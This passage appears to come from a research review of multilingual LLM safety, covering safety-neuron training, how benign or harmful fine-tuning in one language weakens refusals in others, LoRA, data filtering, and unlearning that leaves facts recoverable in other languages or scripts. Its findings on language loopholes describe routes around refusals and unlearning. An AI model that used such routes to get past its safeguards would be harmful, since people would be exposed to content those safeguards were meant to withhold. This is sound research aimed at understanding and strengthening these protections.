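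This means that training almost any weights on Bengali refusals should make the model refuse more in Bengali. So to show that the choice of neurons matters, researchers have to compare the chosen neurons with random ones trained on the same examples. Zhang and colleagues and Miao and colleagues both did this. So did Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*. They trained 0.03% of the weights of models that accept images as well as text, and tested the models in ten languages on requests where the danger was mainly in the image or mainly in the text.

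The last column shows how much of the improvement random neurons achieved. The first six rows are for MultiJail.

| | Compliance before | Random neurons trained | Chosen neurons trained | Share of improvement from random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Gemma 2 | 10.9% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 62% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3 | 19.9% | 19.5% | 8.8% | 4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 31.5% | 13.1% | 2.2% | 63% |
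| Miao and colleagues, Gemma 2 | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% | 16% |
| Miao and colleagues, Qwen3 | 28.1% | 26.9% | 8.3% | 6% |
| Miao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 85% |
| Shi and colleagues, Qwen3-VL, images | 30.7% | 7.7% | 6.2% | 94% |
| Shi and colleagues, Qwen3-VL, text | 19.6% | 7.3% | 5.5% | 87% |

The chosen neurons always did better, but often not by much. Only the text version of Qwen3 gained almost nothing from random neurons, and even there they produced 42% of the improvement on AdvBench-x in one study and 60% in the other. Shi and colleagues call their safety neurons irreplaceable targets for training, which is hard to accept when random ones delivered around nine tenths of the gain.

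The Llama 3.1 result is also hard to reconcile with Miao and colleagues' theory. They assume that a language's safety gradient is close to zero outside its own safety pathways, in which case training random pathways should have had almost no effect.

Linking the neurons into pathways may not add much either. On Gemma 2, training all the safety neurons without regard to pathways gave 2.9% compliance, compared with 2.3% for training the pathways. On Qwen3 the difference was much larger (23.7% without regard to pathways and 8.3% with them), but training a set of 4,773 of the 5,038 pathways also left compliance at 23.5%. It is surprising that the other 265 could make so much difference, and repeated training runs would show whether they did.

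Comparisons between the papers are even less reliable. Zhang and colleagues report that the original Llama 3.1 complied with 72.9% of the Bengali requests in AdvBench-x, while Miao and colleagues report 40.1% for the same model and benchmark. Yet the two papers give identical scores for several competing methods. Those scores were apparently carried over from one test setup to another, so we can't use them to tell which method is best.

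### Does targeted training do less damage?

The main argument for training so few weights is that it should leave the rest of the model's abilities alone. The clearest evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who kept the training examples the same and varied which outputs small trainable adapters could change. The table gives compliance on MultiJail and accuracy on MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in several languages, both in percent:

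| Outputs the adapters could change | Qwen3: compliance | Qwen3: math | Llama 3.1: compliance | Llama 3.1: math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.4 | 56.0 | 26.5 | 47.0 |
| All outputs | 5.5 | 44.4 | 4.7 | 38.1 |
| On any of the six languages' lists | 6.4 | 58.5 | 4.9 | 46.2 |
| On all six lists | 7.5 | 58.0 | 5.3 | 46.1 |
| English list, same number | 8.3 | 45.0 | 6.8 | 43.9 |

Restricting the adapters to the shared outputs avoided nearly all of the damage to math but slightly raised compliance. Allowing changes to outputs on any of the six lists protected math just as well and reduced compliance a little further, even though that set was 6 to 11 times as large. So the benefit does not seem to depend on the outputs being shared. The shared outputs did better than an equally small English set, though on Qwen3 the difference in compliance was only about 15 answers out of 1,900.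 The English set's poor math score is puzzling, since the larger set presumably included the same English outputs but did not cause that damage.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger contrast. Training all of Gemma 2's weights cut its MMLU score from 79.0% to 12.9%, while training only the safety neurons left it at 79.4%. A score of 12.9% is well below what guessing would give, which suggests that the fully trained model had often stopped giving usable answers. This is not surprising if every training example is a harmful request followed by a refusal. Developers normally mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers, which serve the same purpose as a retain set in unlearning, so full training without them is a weak baseline.

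A model that keeps its math ability can still become less useful if it refuses harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues offer only a few examples, such as a model that still gave a recipe when asked for a "Chocolate Bomb" dessert. The main text of *Safety Kernel* reports no test for such refusals. Miao and colleagues used XSTest, which includes 250 safe English requests that sound dangerous. Refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma 2 and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama 3.1, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% (4 requests to 14) in Qwen3. Shi and colleagues also saw a small rise, from 0% to 2%.

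These English results may miss the worst cases. Targeted training changes refusals most in languages such as Bengali and Swahili, so a model is most likely to start refusing harmless requests in those languages. Miao and colleagues found almost no refusals in five languages on MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, but its ordinary exam questions give a model little reason to refuse. A better test would use harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, asked in Swahili.

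### What would show that targeted training is more local?

Training a small set of weights clearly does less damage than training the whole model only on refusals. It is unknown whether those weights have to belong to safety neurons, because the comparisons with random neurons report only compliance. If training a random 0.5% of the weights preserved math and general knowledge equally well, those abilities would be protected by the small size of the change, and choosing safety neurons would affect only how strongly the model refuses.

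The methods also need to be compared at the same compliance rate. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the unrestricted adapters did the most damage but also made the model refuse more harmful requests than the shared outputs did. Stopping their training earlier might have matched the shared outputs on both safety and math. The comparison should also include full training with ordinary requests mixed in, since that is what a developer would use.

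To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers could train two equally large sets of safety neurons, one shared between languages and one specific to English, and leave a language such as Bengali out of the training examples. If the shared neurons carry refusals across languages, training them should work much better in Bengali than training the English-specific ones. Tests on held-out languages have so far lacked this control, so their success may only mean that training on refusals in many languages generalizes to one more.

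Shi and colleagues' results give some reason to expect an effect. The safety neurons of French, Spanish and German overlapped by about 55% to 60%, compared with 30% to 40% between Chinese and European languages. Training the German safety neurons also improved safety in French and Spanish more than training the Chinese ones did. But both sets reduced compliance, and random neurons performed so well in the same study that we can't easily tell how much of that reduction the overlap explains.

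## Does ordinary fine-tuning in one language weaken safety in another?

Ordinary fine-tuning in one language can weaken a model's refusals in another, even if every training example is harmless. It can also make the model refuse more. The outcome depends on the model, the training language and the language of the requests, and researchers can't yet predict it. Most of the evidence comes from one large study of small models.

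### Why would harmless examples weaken refusals?

A company that fine-tunes a model on recipes or customer emails doesn't intend to change how the model handles dangerous requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was an early report that such training can weaken refusals anyway, though less than training on harmful examples does.

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety quickly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. Llama's compliance rate on harmful English requests rose from 6% to 75%, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 7% to 64%. MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge, fell less, from 69% to 55% in Llama and from 74% to 70% in Qwen.

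One explanation is that helpful answers and refusals require opposite changes to the same weights. To test this, Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful training examples. Llama's compliance still reached 53% after training on these examples and 67% with low-conflict examples picked another way, compared with 76% for random examples. Gradient conflict at the start of training therefore seems to explain only part of the damage.

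Fine-tuning can also come into conflict with safety partway through training. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that refusals depend on a few directions in which the loss curves sharply. Fine-tuning may at first move the weights at right angles to these directions and later turn toward them.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how fine-tuning can weaken refusals even if it doesn't initially change the weight they depend on. Both weights start at zero. Refusals depend only on a, and changing it raises the refusal loss by 5a². The fine-tuning loss is −b − ab. At first its slope along a is zero, so training only increases b. Once b is positive, increasing a also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training increases a too. After a short time t, b is about t and a is about t²/2, so the refusal loss has risen by about 5t⁴/4, and doubling t makes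 that rise about 16 times as large.

Springer and colleagues prove a similar fourth-power law for any model that meets certain conditions. Their main experiments, on two small models, tested the simpler claim that models become more harmful as fine-tuning moves their weights further along the directions that matter for safety. This was broadly true when they trained all the weights. If the theory is right, a harmless Portuguese example could have no immediate effect on English refusals but still contribute to damaging them later.

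The ability to refuse seems to survive the damage, much as facts often survive unlearning. After Guo and colleagues trained their models on 100 Alpaca examples, ten examples of refusals brought compliance back to 0%. They locate the problem in the last layers, which turn a recognized danger into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97% of its preference for refusing. But the final layer's output almost completely determines the next word, so this swap would have worked wherever the damage was. All their tests were in English, so they don't show whether the damage crosses languages.

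Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* that fine-tuning on harmful examples in one language weakens safety in others. This fits the evidence that languages share some of the neurons refusals depend on. Fine-tuning on harmless examples has less consistent effects.

### What LoRA changes in the weights

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

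W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Training changes only A and B. A has r rows and B has r columns, where r is the rank. The constant α scales the addition. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first.

For an input x, the layer's output shifts by (α/r)B(Ax). Ax contains only r numbers, and two inputs with the same Ax get the same shift, whatever their languages. ROME's rank-one edits spread in a similar way. LoRA trains few numbers, but the product BA can change every weight in the matrix, so LoRA doesn't separate languages as X-MOD's modules do. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weights and that these cause much of the forgetting. Weakening them after training restored much of the model's ability to predict ordinary text, with little loss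 of performance on the new task.

LoRA protected refusals well in Guo and colleagues' shortest runs, but less well in longer ones. These are compliance rates in percent:

| | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |

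### The same examples in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of harmless fine-tuning across languages in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They had a language model write 1,000 English requests with answers, checked by hand that none concerned safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then used LoRA to fine-tune two sizes each of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 in one language at a time.

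Each combination had three random seeds and ran for either one or three passes through the data, which gave 324 models. With the six originals and 27 models trained at a gentler setting, the total was 357. The researchers tested the models on 440 harmful requests about 44 topics, both in English and in the training language. This is how compliance changed in five of the six original models after one pass:

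| Model | Requests in English | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Large rises, except after Irish | Large rises, except in Irish |
| Gemma 3 4B | Almost no change after English, mostly falls after other languages | Sharp rises, up to fourfold in Portuguese |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Rises after every language | Mixed |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Rises after every language | Rises only in English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish |
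| Qwen3 0.6B | Falls, except after Chinese | Falls, except in Chinese |

Gemma 3 4B usually looked safer in English tests after fine-tuning in another language. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese, an increase that testing only in English would have missed. Llama 3.2 3B often had the opposite problem. Training it in Danish or Greek made it comply with more harmful requests in English but not in the training language, so testing only in the training language would have missed the damage.

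Training in Irish may have had unusual effects because the Irish examples were poor. Native speakers judged 17% of the sampled Irish examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

### Was the model safer, or just less able to answer?

Before fine-tuning, these models usually complied less in other languages than in English. Larger models tend to comply more in languages such as Korean and Bengali than in English. The small models may often have failed to write a usable answer, which the test would not count as compliance. After five passes through the data, compliance frequently fell to zero, apparently because the models had broken down.

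Some of the rise in Portuguese compliance could therefore have come from the model getting better at answering in Portuguese. Hawkins and colleagues raise this possibility but found little evidence for it when they measured how well each model predicted Wikipedia text in its training language. Only Irish showed consistent changes.

General ability in English did not explain the changes in compliance either. Gemma 3 1B models that scored higher on a shortened version of MMLU tended to comply more, while Llama 3.2 1B lost ability as its compliance rose. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, compliance in English generally fell while ability stayed the same or improved. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that safety is largely independent of ability, though it is more precise to say that the relationship differs between models. A developer therefore can't use a stable MMLU score as evidence that refusals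 are intact.

The exception is Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model. It also followed harmless instructions less often, so its lower compliance with harmful requests probably reflects general damage.

The researchers also report that in two thirds of cases, training in another language raised compliance in that language by a larger factor than English training raised compliance in English. But these factors depend on the starting rate. Hindi training multiplied Gemma 3 1B's compliance in Hindi by 2.5, from 16.6% to 42.0%, a rise of about 25 points. English training multiplied its compliance in English by only 2.2, from 30.2% to 65.5%, but that was a rise of about 35 points.

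### How much depends on the training settings?

Hawkins and colleagues set α/r to 8 and the learning rate to 0.00005. Multiplying the two gives an effective rate of about 0.0004, which is high compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and they chose it to make sure the models changed. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA works best with a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so the setting is less extreme than it looks. Still, results at a quarter of that strength were often different. The table shows compliance in percent before training, after gentler training (α/r = 2) and after the main training (α/r = 8):

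| Model and training language | Requests in English | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, English | 30.2 → 44.1 → 65.5 | Same |
| Gemma 3 1B, Portuguese | 30.2 → 36.8 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 42.5 → 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Hindi | 30.2 → 44.8 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 43.3 → 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, English | 34.5 → 35.0 → 38.4 | Same |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Portuguese | 34.5 → 42.1 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.9 → 25.8 |
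| Llama 3.2 1B, Hindi | 34.5 → 43.0 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 25.3 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, English | 83.2 → 66.8 → 69.8 | Same |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Portuguese | 83.2 → 68.6 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 47.9 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Hindi | 83.2 → 46.0 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 12.6 → 4.8 |

Hawkins and colleagues say every model still changed significantly at the gentler setting, but Llama's English compliance rose by only half a point after English training. After Hindi training, Llama's Hindi compliance rose slightly at the gentler setting but fell by 9 points at the stronger main setting.

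Better training settings may prevent much of the damage. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps cut unsafe answers after harmless training from 16% to about 5%. The results from Hawkins and colleagues are therefore weaker evidence that fine-tuning usually causes this damage than that it can.

### Did the models' internal representations change?

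To look for a cause, Hawkins and colleagues averaged each model's representations of 44 harmful English requests and of 44 harmless ones, about four fifths of the way through its layers. They subtracted one average from the other:

v = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

They then measured how far v moved after fine-tuning, using the two dimensions that captured most of the movement. English training moved v the furthest in five of the six models, yet often changed compliance the least. Small movements of v coincided with large rises in compliance in both Llama models and with more refusals in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. In all four, compliance was closer to its original level when v moved further. The other two models showed no consistent pattern.

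Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a small disturbance leaves a model uncertain, and that Llama then tends to comply while the other two models tend to refuse. This is possible, but how far v moved is a poor guide to how refusals should change, because the direction matters too. A large movement at right angles to everything that refusals depend on would leave them intact. All the requests were in English, so it isn't surprising that English training moved their representations the most. There were only nine training languages, so the large movement and small change in compliance after English training could by themselves account for much of the pattern.

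### The missing combinations

In their main experiments, Hawkins and colleagues tested 17 of the 81 possible combinations of nine training languages and nine request languages. They did not, for example, test whether Spanish training affects safety in Greek. More importantly, they did not test the English-trained models on requests in the other eight languages. A developer who fine-tunes on English records and serves users in Portugal would need that test. Without it, we also can't tell whether Portuguese training raised compliance with Portuguese requests because it was in Portuguese, or whether any training would have done so.

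A smaller experiment tested both directions between English and Hindi, at the gentler setting, with models of 8 to 14 billion weights. Llama 3.1 8B complied more with English requests after training in either language, but English training had the larger effect. In Llama 3.2 1B, Hindi training had the larger effect on English. The Qwen models again complied less after training.

Translation makes the non-English results less certain. Native speakers checked all the translated requests, but a machine translated the answers back into English before another model judged them. In samples of 100 answers, these translations were accurate 99% of the time for Hindi and 74% for Irish and Tagalog. Judging whether a model complied doesn't require a perfect translation, so translation errors probably matter little outside Irish and Tagalog.

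### Filtering the training data

A developer could try to remove the most damaging examples before fine-tuning. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, do this with a method called MMSafe:

1. **Find the relevant layers.** Weaken and strengthen each layer by 20%, and count how much the number of refusals differs between the two. Choose the layer with the largest total difference across 18 languages, plus two more for each language.
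2. **Score each example.** In each chosen layer, compare the example's representation with the average for safe examples and the average for unsafe ones. The score is its cosine similarity to the unsafe average minus its similarity to the safe one.
3. **Filter.** Add the shared layer's score to the mean score of the two language-specific layers, and train only on the 20% of examples with the lowest totals.

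Layer 8 of Llama 3.1 mattered in many languages, but layers 12 to 14 stood out for Japanese and Korean, and layers 18 and 19 for Dutch. High-scoring examples were often harmless stories about crime or disasters, or ordinary text with dangerous-sounding words.

The researchers fine-tuned four models with LoRA on two multilingual collections and tested them on three safety benchmarks. On average, models trained on filtered data gave 60.7% fewer harmful responses than models trained on the same number of random examples. Filtering with a single layer reduced harmful responses by about 55%, and did very slightly better than MMSafe on Llama 3.1. Using several layers helps on average, but filtering with one layer gives most of the benefit. Scores on math, coding and multilingual comprehension stayed about the same or improved after MMSafe training.

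The average combines two very different reductions, about 39% for Aya, a general set of instructions in 65 languages, and about 82% for the examples labeled safe in a dataset built for safety classifiers. The second collection may contain many refusals, and MMSafe's safe reference examples came partly from the same dataset. The filter could therefore have been selecting refusals to train on as well as removing damaging examples. The researchers did not test how often the models refuse harmless requests, which would help settle this. They also give no results for the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the original safety the filter preserved.

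Filtering might help less with data like that of Hawkins and colleagues, who had already checked that their examples were unrelated to safety. The content was also nearly the same in all nine languages, yet the effects differed widely. A content-based filter would not address whatever caused those differences.

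## How does a language's share of the training data change the answer?

A language's data share probably affects how far an intervention spreads, but it does not reliably predict which languages the intervention will reach. English often works well as a source language, while some other high-resource languages work badly, and after unlearning, a model can still retain a fact in either a high-resource or a low-resource language. Languages with little training text also tend to differ from English in script and grammar and to get less safety training. Few studies separate these differences from data share.

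### Source share and evaluation share

Data share can matter both for the language in which a developer intervenes and for the language in which a user asks. A larger share could mean that the training data contained more examples of a fact or a refusal in that language, so the model represents it more strongly. It could also tie the language more closely to the weights that other languages use. In the user's language, data share affects how much an intervention could remove, because it can't remove facts the model never learned or refusals the model doesn't give.

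For one small training step, the two languages are interchangeable, because g_A · g_B is the same in both directions. This changes if the developer trains until the source language reaches a target. Suppose the gradients stay constant and training stops once the loss in language A has changed by Δ. This takes Δ / (η‖g_A‖²) steps, where ‖g_A‖ is the length of A's gradient. Multiplying by the effect of each step on language B gives

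change in L_B ≈ Δ × (‖g_B‖ / ‖g_A‖) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradients. If B's gradient is twice as long as A's and the cosine is 0.5, training in A until its loss has changed by 1 also changes B's loss by 1. Training in B until its loss has changed by 1 changes A's loss by only 0.25. Two languages can therefore affect each other very unequally even though the overlap between them is the same in both directions. Data share could influence both the cosine and the lengths, and the formula doesn't imply that the high-resource language has the longer gradient.

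### Unlearning tested in 174 languages and scripts

The widest test of unlearning comes from Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. It covers 174 combinations of language and script, which they class as 27 high-resource, 46 medium-resource and 101 low-resource. They taught three small models about TOFU's invented authors, using a separate copy of each model for each of 27 languages, which gave 81 models. Each of these then unlearned a tenth of the authors in the same language it had been taught in. The unlearning methods were SimNPO, gradient difference and RMU, which disrupts a model's internal representations of the forget set.

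Methods that push harder tend to spread forgetting further, so the researchers stopped each run once the model had lost about 95% of the taught knowledge in the source language. They measured this loss against a model that had never learned about those authors. They also varied the language of the question and the language of the answer separately. These are the average shares of the taught knowledge that each method removed, in percent:

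| | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer in the source language | 97.2 | 99.7 | 100.2 |
| Question in another language, answer in the source language | 91.0 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
| Question and answer in another language | 81.8 | 110.5 | 63.5 |
| Other languages that lost at least 90% | 30.0 | 71.1 | 18.0 |

Figures above 100 mean that the answer became less probable than in the model that never learned it. Even when the methods caused the same amount of forgetting in the source language, the amount that spread to other languages still differed widely, so the methods' strength can't be the only reason for the difference.

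Across the whole benchmark, fewer than a fifth of the other combinations of question and answer language showed removal as complete as the trained one. This standard is strict because removal in the trained language was almost complete. Gradient difference succeeded in most languages by the looser standard in the last row, but deleting a home address requires the strict one.

The results do not show that low-resource languages are the main weakness. For each unlearned model, Skow and colleagues identified the language in which it retained the largest fraction of the taught knowledge. Most of the languages they identified often were low-resource, but so are 58% of the languages in the benchmark. With RMU, the identified language was high-resource in more than half of the 70 models they compared.

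They counted only languages in which the model had clearly learned the facts. In a related comparison, this rule left between 36 and 117 of the 173 other languages, depending on the model. A language with very little training text can therefore be excluded before unlearning begins, because the model never learned to give the answer in it. This protects the woman in Lyon somewhat, but only until someone improves the model's command of that language.

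Languages that gained more from the teaching also tended to lose more from unlearning, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.90 when both the question and the answer changed language. The same floor effect that complicated Xiang and colleagues' results accounts for part of this correlation.

### Is English the best source language?

In a second experiment, Skow and colleagues taught each model the facts in six languages together, then used SimNPO to unlearn them in one, two or three of those languages. Across three sets of languages and three models, English was the best single language for unlearning in eight of nine cases. In those eight cases, the other five languages kept 64% to 77% of the taught knowledge after unlearning in English, compared with 90% to 94% after unlearning in the worst language.

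This fits the strong effect of English in Xiang and colleagues' tests, but it is weak evidence about data share because English is unusual in other ways, such as usually dominating the fine-tuning examples. And in a set of six high-resource languages, the worst source still left 91% to 94% of the knowledge in place.

The best single sources also don't necessarily make the best group. In that same set, the language that did worst as a single source was part of the best trio for all three models. One reason may be that the researchers scored each trio by the knowledge left in the three languages not used for unlearning. If unlearning in other languages rarely removes knowledge from a particular language, using that language as a source takes a difficult case out of the average.

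Their remedy, COVER, chooses source languages by how well they cover the rest. It takes harmless examples in every language and calculates a margin for each pair:

margin = similarity to the example's translation − highest similarity to any other example

The similarities are between the model's internal representations, and a large margin means the model clearly matches a sentence with its translation. COVER scores each remaining language by its largest margin with any chosen source. It then ranks the possible groups of sources using the average scores, the lowest scores and the results of earlier unlearning runs.

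Choosing three source languages with COVER left 8% to 27% less knowledge in the remaining languages than an average choice of three did. On a separate set of documents, the reduction was 21%, or 8.7 points, but over all six languages it was only 4.8 points. On real news articles with human translations, the reduction in the remaining languages was 1% to 6%. The share of the models' free answers that revealed the whole fact fell from between 27% and 29% to about 25%. COVER therefore improves the choice of languages, but it doesn't come close to deleting the knowledge.

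After unlearning in all six languages, an average of 14% of answers across the nine cases still revealed the whole fact, compared with 55% after unlearning in English alone. But the share of answers that were gibberish rose from 3% to 17%. COVER is a compromise between these two approaches. A developer can use it without knowing any language's data share, by measuring the margins directly, which is useful when the training mixture is secret.

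### Separating resource level from script

In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed a smaller test that balances resource level against script. They invented 250 people with 20 attributes each, such as a job or a favorite animal, and wrote questions about them in 12 languages. They taught Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B facts about 200 of these people in four languages, then made the models unlearn some of the people in the same four languages. They also tested the models in four languages they had not used for either step.

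One version taught the facts in four languages with the Latin alphabet, and the other in four languages with other scripts. Each group of four had two high-resource and two low-resource languages. The table shows how much the per-token probability of the correct answer fell in the unused languages after the models unlearned two people. The figures are percentages, averaged over four unlearning methods:

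| Model and script of teaching | High-resource | Low-resource | Latin script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, Latin | 39 | 44 | 47 | 36 |
| Gemma 3, other | 30 | 33 | 25 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5, Latin | 38 | 36 | 44 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5, other | 37 | 23 | 39 | 22 |

Resource level made a clear difference only in the last row. Script had a more consistent effect. After teaching and unlearning in Latin-script languages, both models forgot more in the unused Latin-script languages with every method. Hwang and colleagues found no general trend by resource level, and larger forget sets did not produce one.

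This balanced design improves on comparing English with whatever low-resource languages are available, but each combination of script and resource level contains only one unused language. In the last row, for example, English is the only high-resource language in the Latin alphabet, so a result for that combination may be specific to English.

### Does data share predict detoxification?

Researchers studying toxic text make stronger claims about data share. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on 300 non-toxic sentences in one of seven languages, then had the models continue toxic sentences in several languages. They attribute success to a language's proportion of the pretraining data and to similar script, but they report no data shares and no statistical test of the relationship.

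Their own results fit the claim poorly. Before training, the model Aya Expanse 8B had an average toxicity score of 23 out of 100. This is how the average changed with each source language:

| Source language | Spanish | German | Arabic | Russian | English | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in points | −10.4 | −9.3 | −2.3 | −0.5 | +2.0 | +8.2 | +9.6 |

A large data share does not seem to make a language a good source, because English, which has a large share, made the model more toxic. An improvement of 2.34 points is reported for English in the paper's text, but the table lists that figure for Arabic. In another model, mT5-large, all seven source languages lowered toxicity by almost the same amount, between 14.2 and 14.9 points.

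Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) tested the relationship in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*. They trained several models on English examples and measured toxicity in up to 16 other languages. Direct preference optimization lowered toxicity, but fine-tuning on non-toxic text raised it, which may help explain the erratic results in *Breaking mBad!*. The drop was larger in languages with more text in Common Crawl, with rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 in magnitude for every model except the Aya ones. A language's share of Common Crawl therefore accounts for roughly 16% to 36% of the variation in the rankings for those models.

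Neplenbroek and colleagues found that similarity to English in family, geography or syntax was not a reliable predictor. Similarity of sentence representations, which had predicted detoxification well for Li and colleagues, did so only for the Gemma 2 models. The Neplenbroek study is the best evidence that an evaluation language's data share matters, but it tested each predictor separately, so it can't show whether data share would still matter after accounting for the others.

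Common Crawl is also only a proxy for the models' training data, and Takase and Honda's estimates suggest that the two can differ widely. The Aya exception is therefore ambiguous. The Aya models' developers deliberately trained them on 23 languages, so Common Crawl may be a poor proxy for their training data, or the chosen mixture may have weakened the effect of data share.

Even where detoxification spread to other languages, it often made the models' output worse in other ways. Afterward, Llama 3.1 answered in the wrong language more often, and the two Aya models wrote less fluently.

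### Refusals in low-resource languages

For refusals, how well the source language is already aligned may matter more than how much training text it has. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* examines refusal directions, which separate a model's internal activity on harmful requests from its activity on harmless ones. Directions taken from languages in which the model refused at least fairly reliably affected refusals in most of the other languages tested, but those from languages in which it rarely refused had no reliable effect, even in their own language.

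Strengthening the English direction restored almost all refusals when the model was tested in a partly aligned language, but only some in the poorly aligned ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a safety mechanism found in English will work equally well in every language.

All three languages the study added use Cyrillic, so script alone can't explain the differences between them. The number of speakers doesn't explain them either, since Belarusian, the partly aligned language, has fewer speakers than one of the poorly aligned languages. Belarusian does have more digital text and language tools than the other two, but it is also closely related to Russian, and the model may handle it well because of what it learned from Russian.

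The study covers only one model and relies on machine translations checked by people without native fluency. It also doesn't measure how much safety training each language received. A shortage of safety neurons is not a convincing alternative explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' overlap figures suggest the opposite.

### Why is data share so hard to isolate?

When a model's training mixture is unpublished, researchers usually sort languages into broad resource classes, but they don't agree on the classes. Neplenbroek and colleagues describe Dutch and Catalan as lower-resource languages, while Skow and colleagues put both in their highest tier. Findings about "low-resource languages" may therefore concern different languages in different papers.

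Tokenization can make a language's share of the training data seem to matter when it doesn't. A model's vocabulary usually splits text in low-resource languages into more pieces, and many unlearning studies report probability per token. Suppose unlearning cuts the probability of a whole answer from 90% to 10% in two languages. If the answer has 5 tokens in the first language, the per-token probability falls by 36%. If it has 15 tokens in the second, the per-token probability falls by only 14%, so unlearning seems much weaker in that language.

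Tokenization may explain some of the results in μ²-Bench. When Qwen2.5 learned and unlearned facts in languages with non-Latin scripts, the per-token probability fell by 62% in high-resource languages and 50% in low-resource ones. When a language model judged the meaning of the answers instead, the drops were 89% and 87%. In the Latin-script version, though, high- and low-resource languages still differed by about 7 points on either measure, so tokenization probably doesn't explain everything.

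Poor translations can have a similar effect. A model may fail to answer a garbled question even if it still retains the fact. Skow and colleagues checked their translations partly by translating them back into English, and in 19 languages more than half of the question-answer pairs failed this check. The back-translation may be at fault, but nobody can tell without speakers of those languages. The researchers excluded only four languages, and only from use in teaching the models. Hwang and colleagues also relied on back-translation without native speakers.

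Script matters even within one language. Skow and colleagues ran unlearning with Hindi questions in one script and tested the same questions in another, keeping the answers in Devanagari. Forgetting was much weaker when the script changed. Differences in grammar or meaning can't explain this, but data share could. The Latin version used formal accent marks that people rarely type, so the model had probably seen very little Hindi written that way.

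### What a controlled experiment would look like

Experiments with cloned languages come closest to isolating the effect of data share. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) made a second English by giving every token a duplicate with a different ID. The two versions have the same grammar, meaning and tokenization, so the researchers could vary each one's share of the training data without introducing other differences between them.

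In small models trained on 1.2 billion tokens, the gradients for a sentence and its clone had an average cosine similarity of 0.07 when the two versions of the language had equal shares of the text. When one version supplied 90% of the text, the average was 0.53. If the two gradients are equally long, a small training step in one version would have 53% as much effect in the other, instead of 7%. Fine-tuning on language tasks in the dominant version also carried over better to the rare one.

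For these clones, a lower share therefore made a language more connected to the dominant one. The usual account of low-resource languages would predict the opposite. This may be because a model with little text in one version has more to gain from reusing what it learned in the other than a model with plenty of text in both, which can learn each separately.

The result did not clearly extend to real languages. When Schäfer and colleagues trained models on English and French, the two languages' gradients were about as similar with unbalanced mixtures as with balanced ones. When French made up only 10% of the text, it benefited from English, especially if the two languages shared tokens, but this benefit faded with longer training. The experiment shows that the proportion of data in each language can change how much two languages share, but it does not show that this explains the differences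 between real languages in today's models.

Researchers could build on this design to test interventions. They would pretrain models in which the clone supplied 1%, 10% or 50% of the text, then repeat the experiment with a real pair such as English and Hindi. They would give both languages the same amount of safety training. They would control how often each fact appeared, as *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) does by training models from scratch on invented biographies that appear at different frequencies. This control would separate the effect of how well a model knows a language from the effect of how often it has seen a particular fact.

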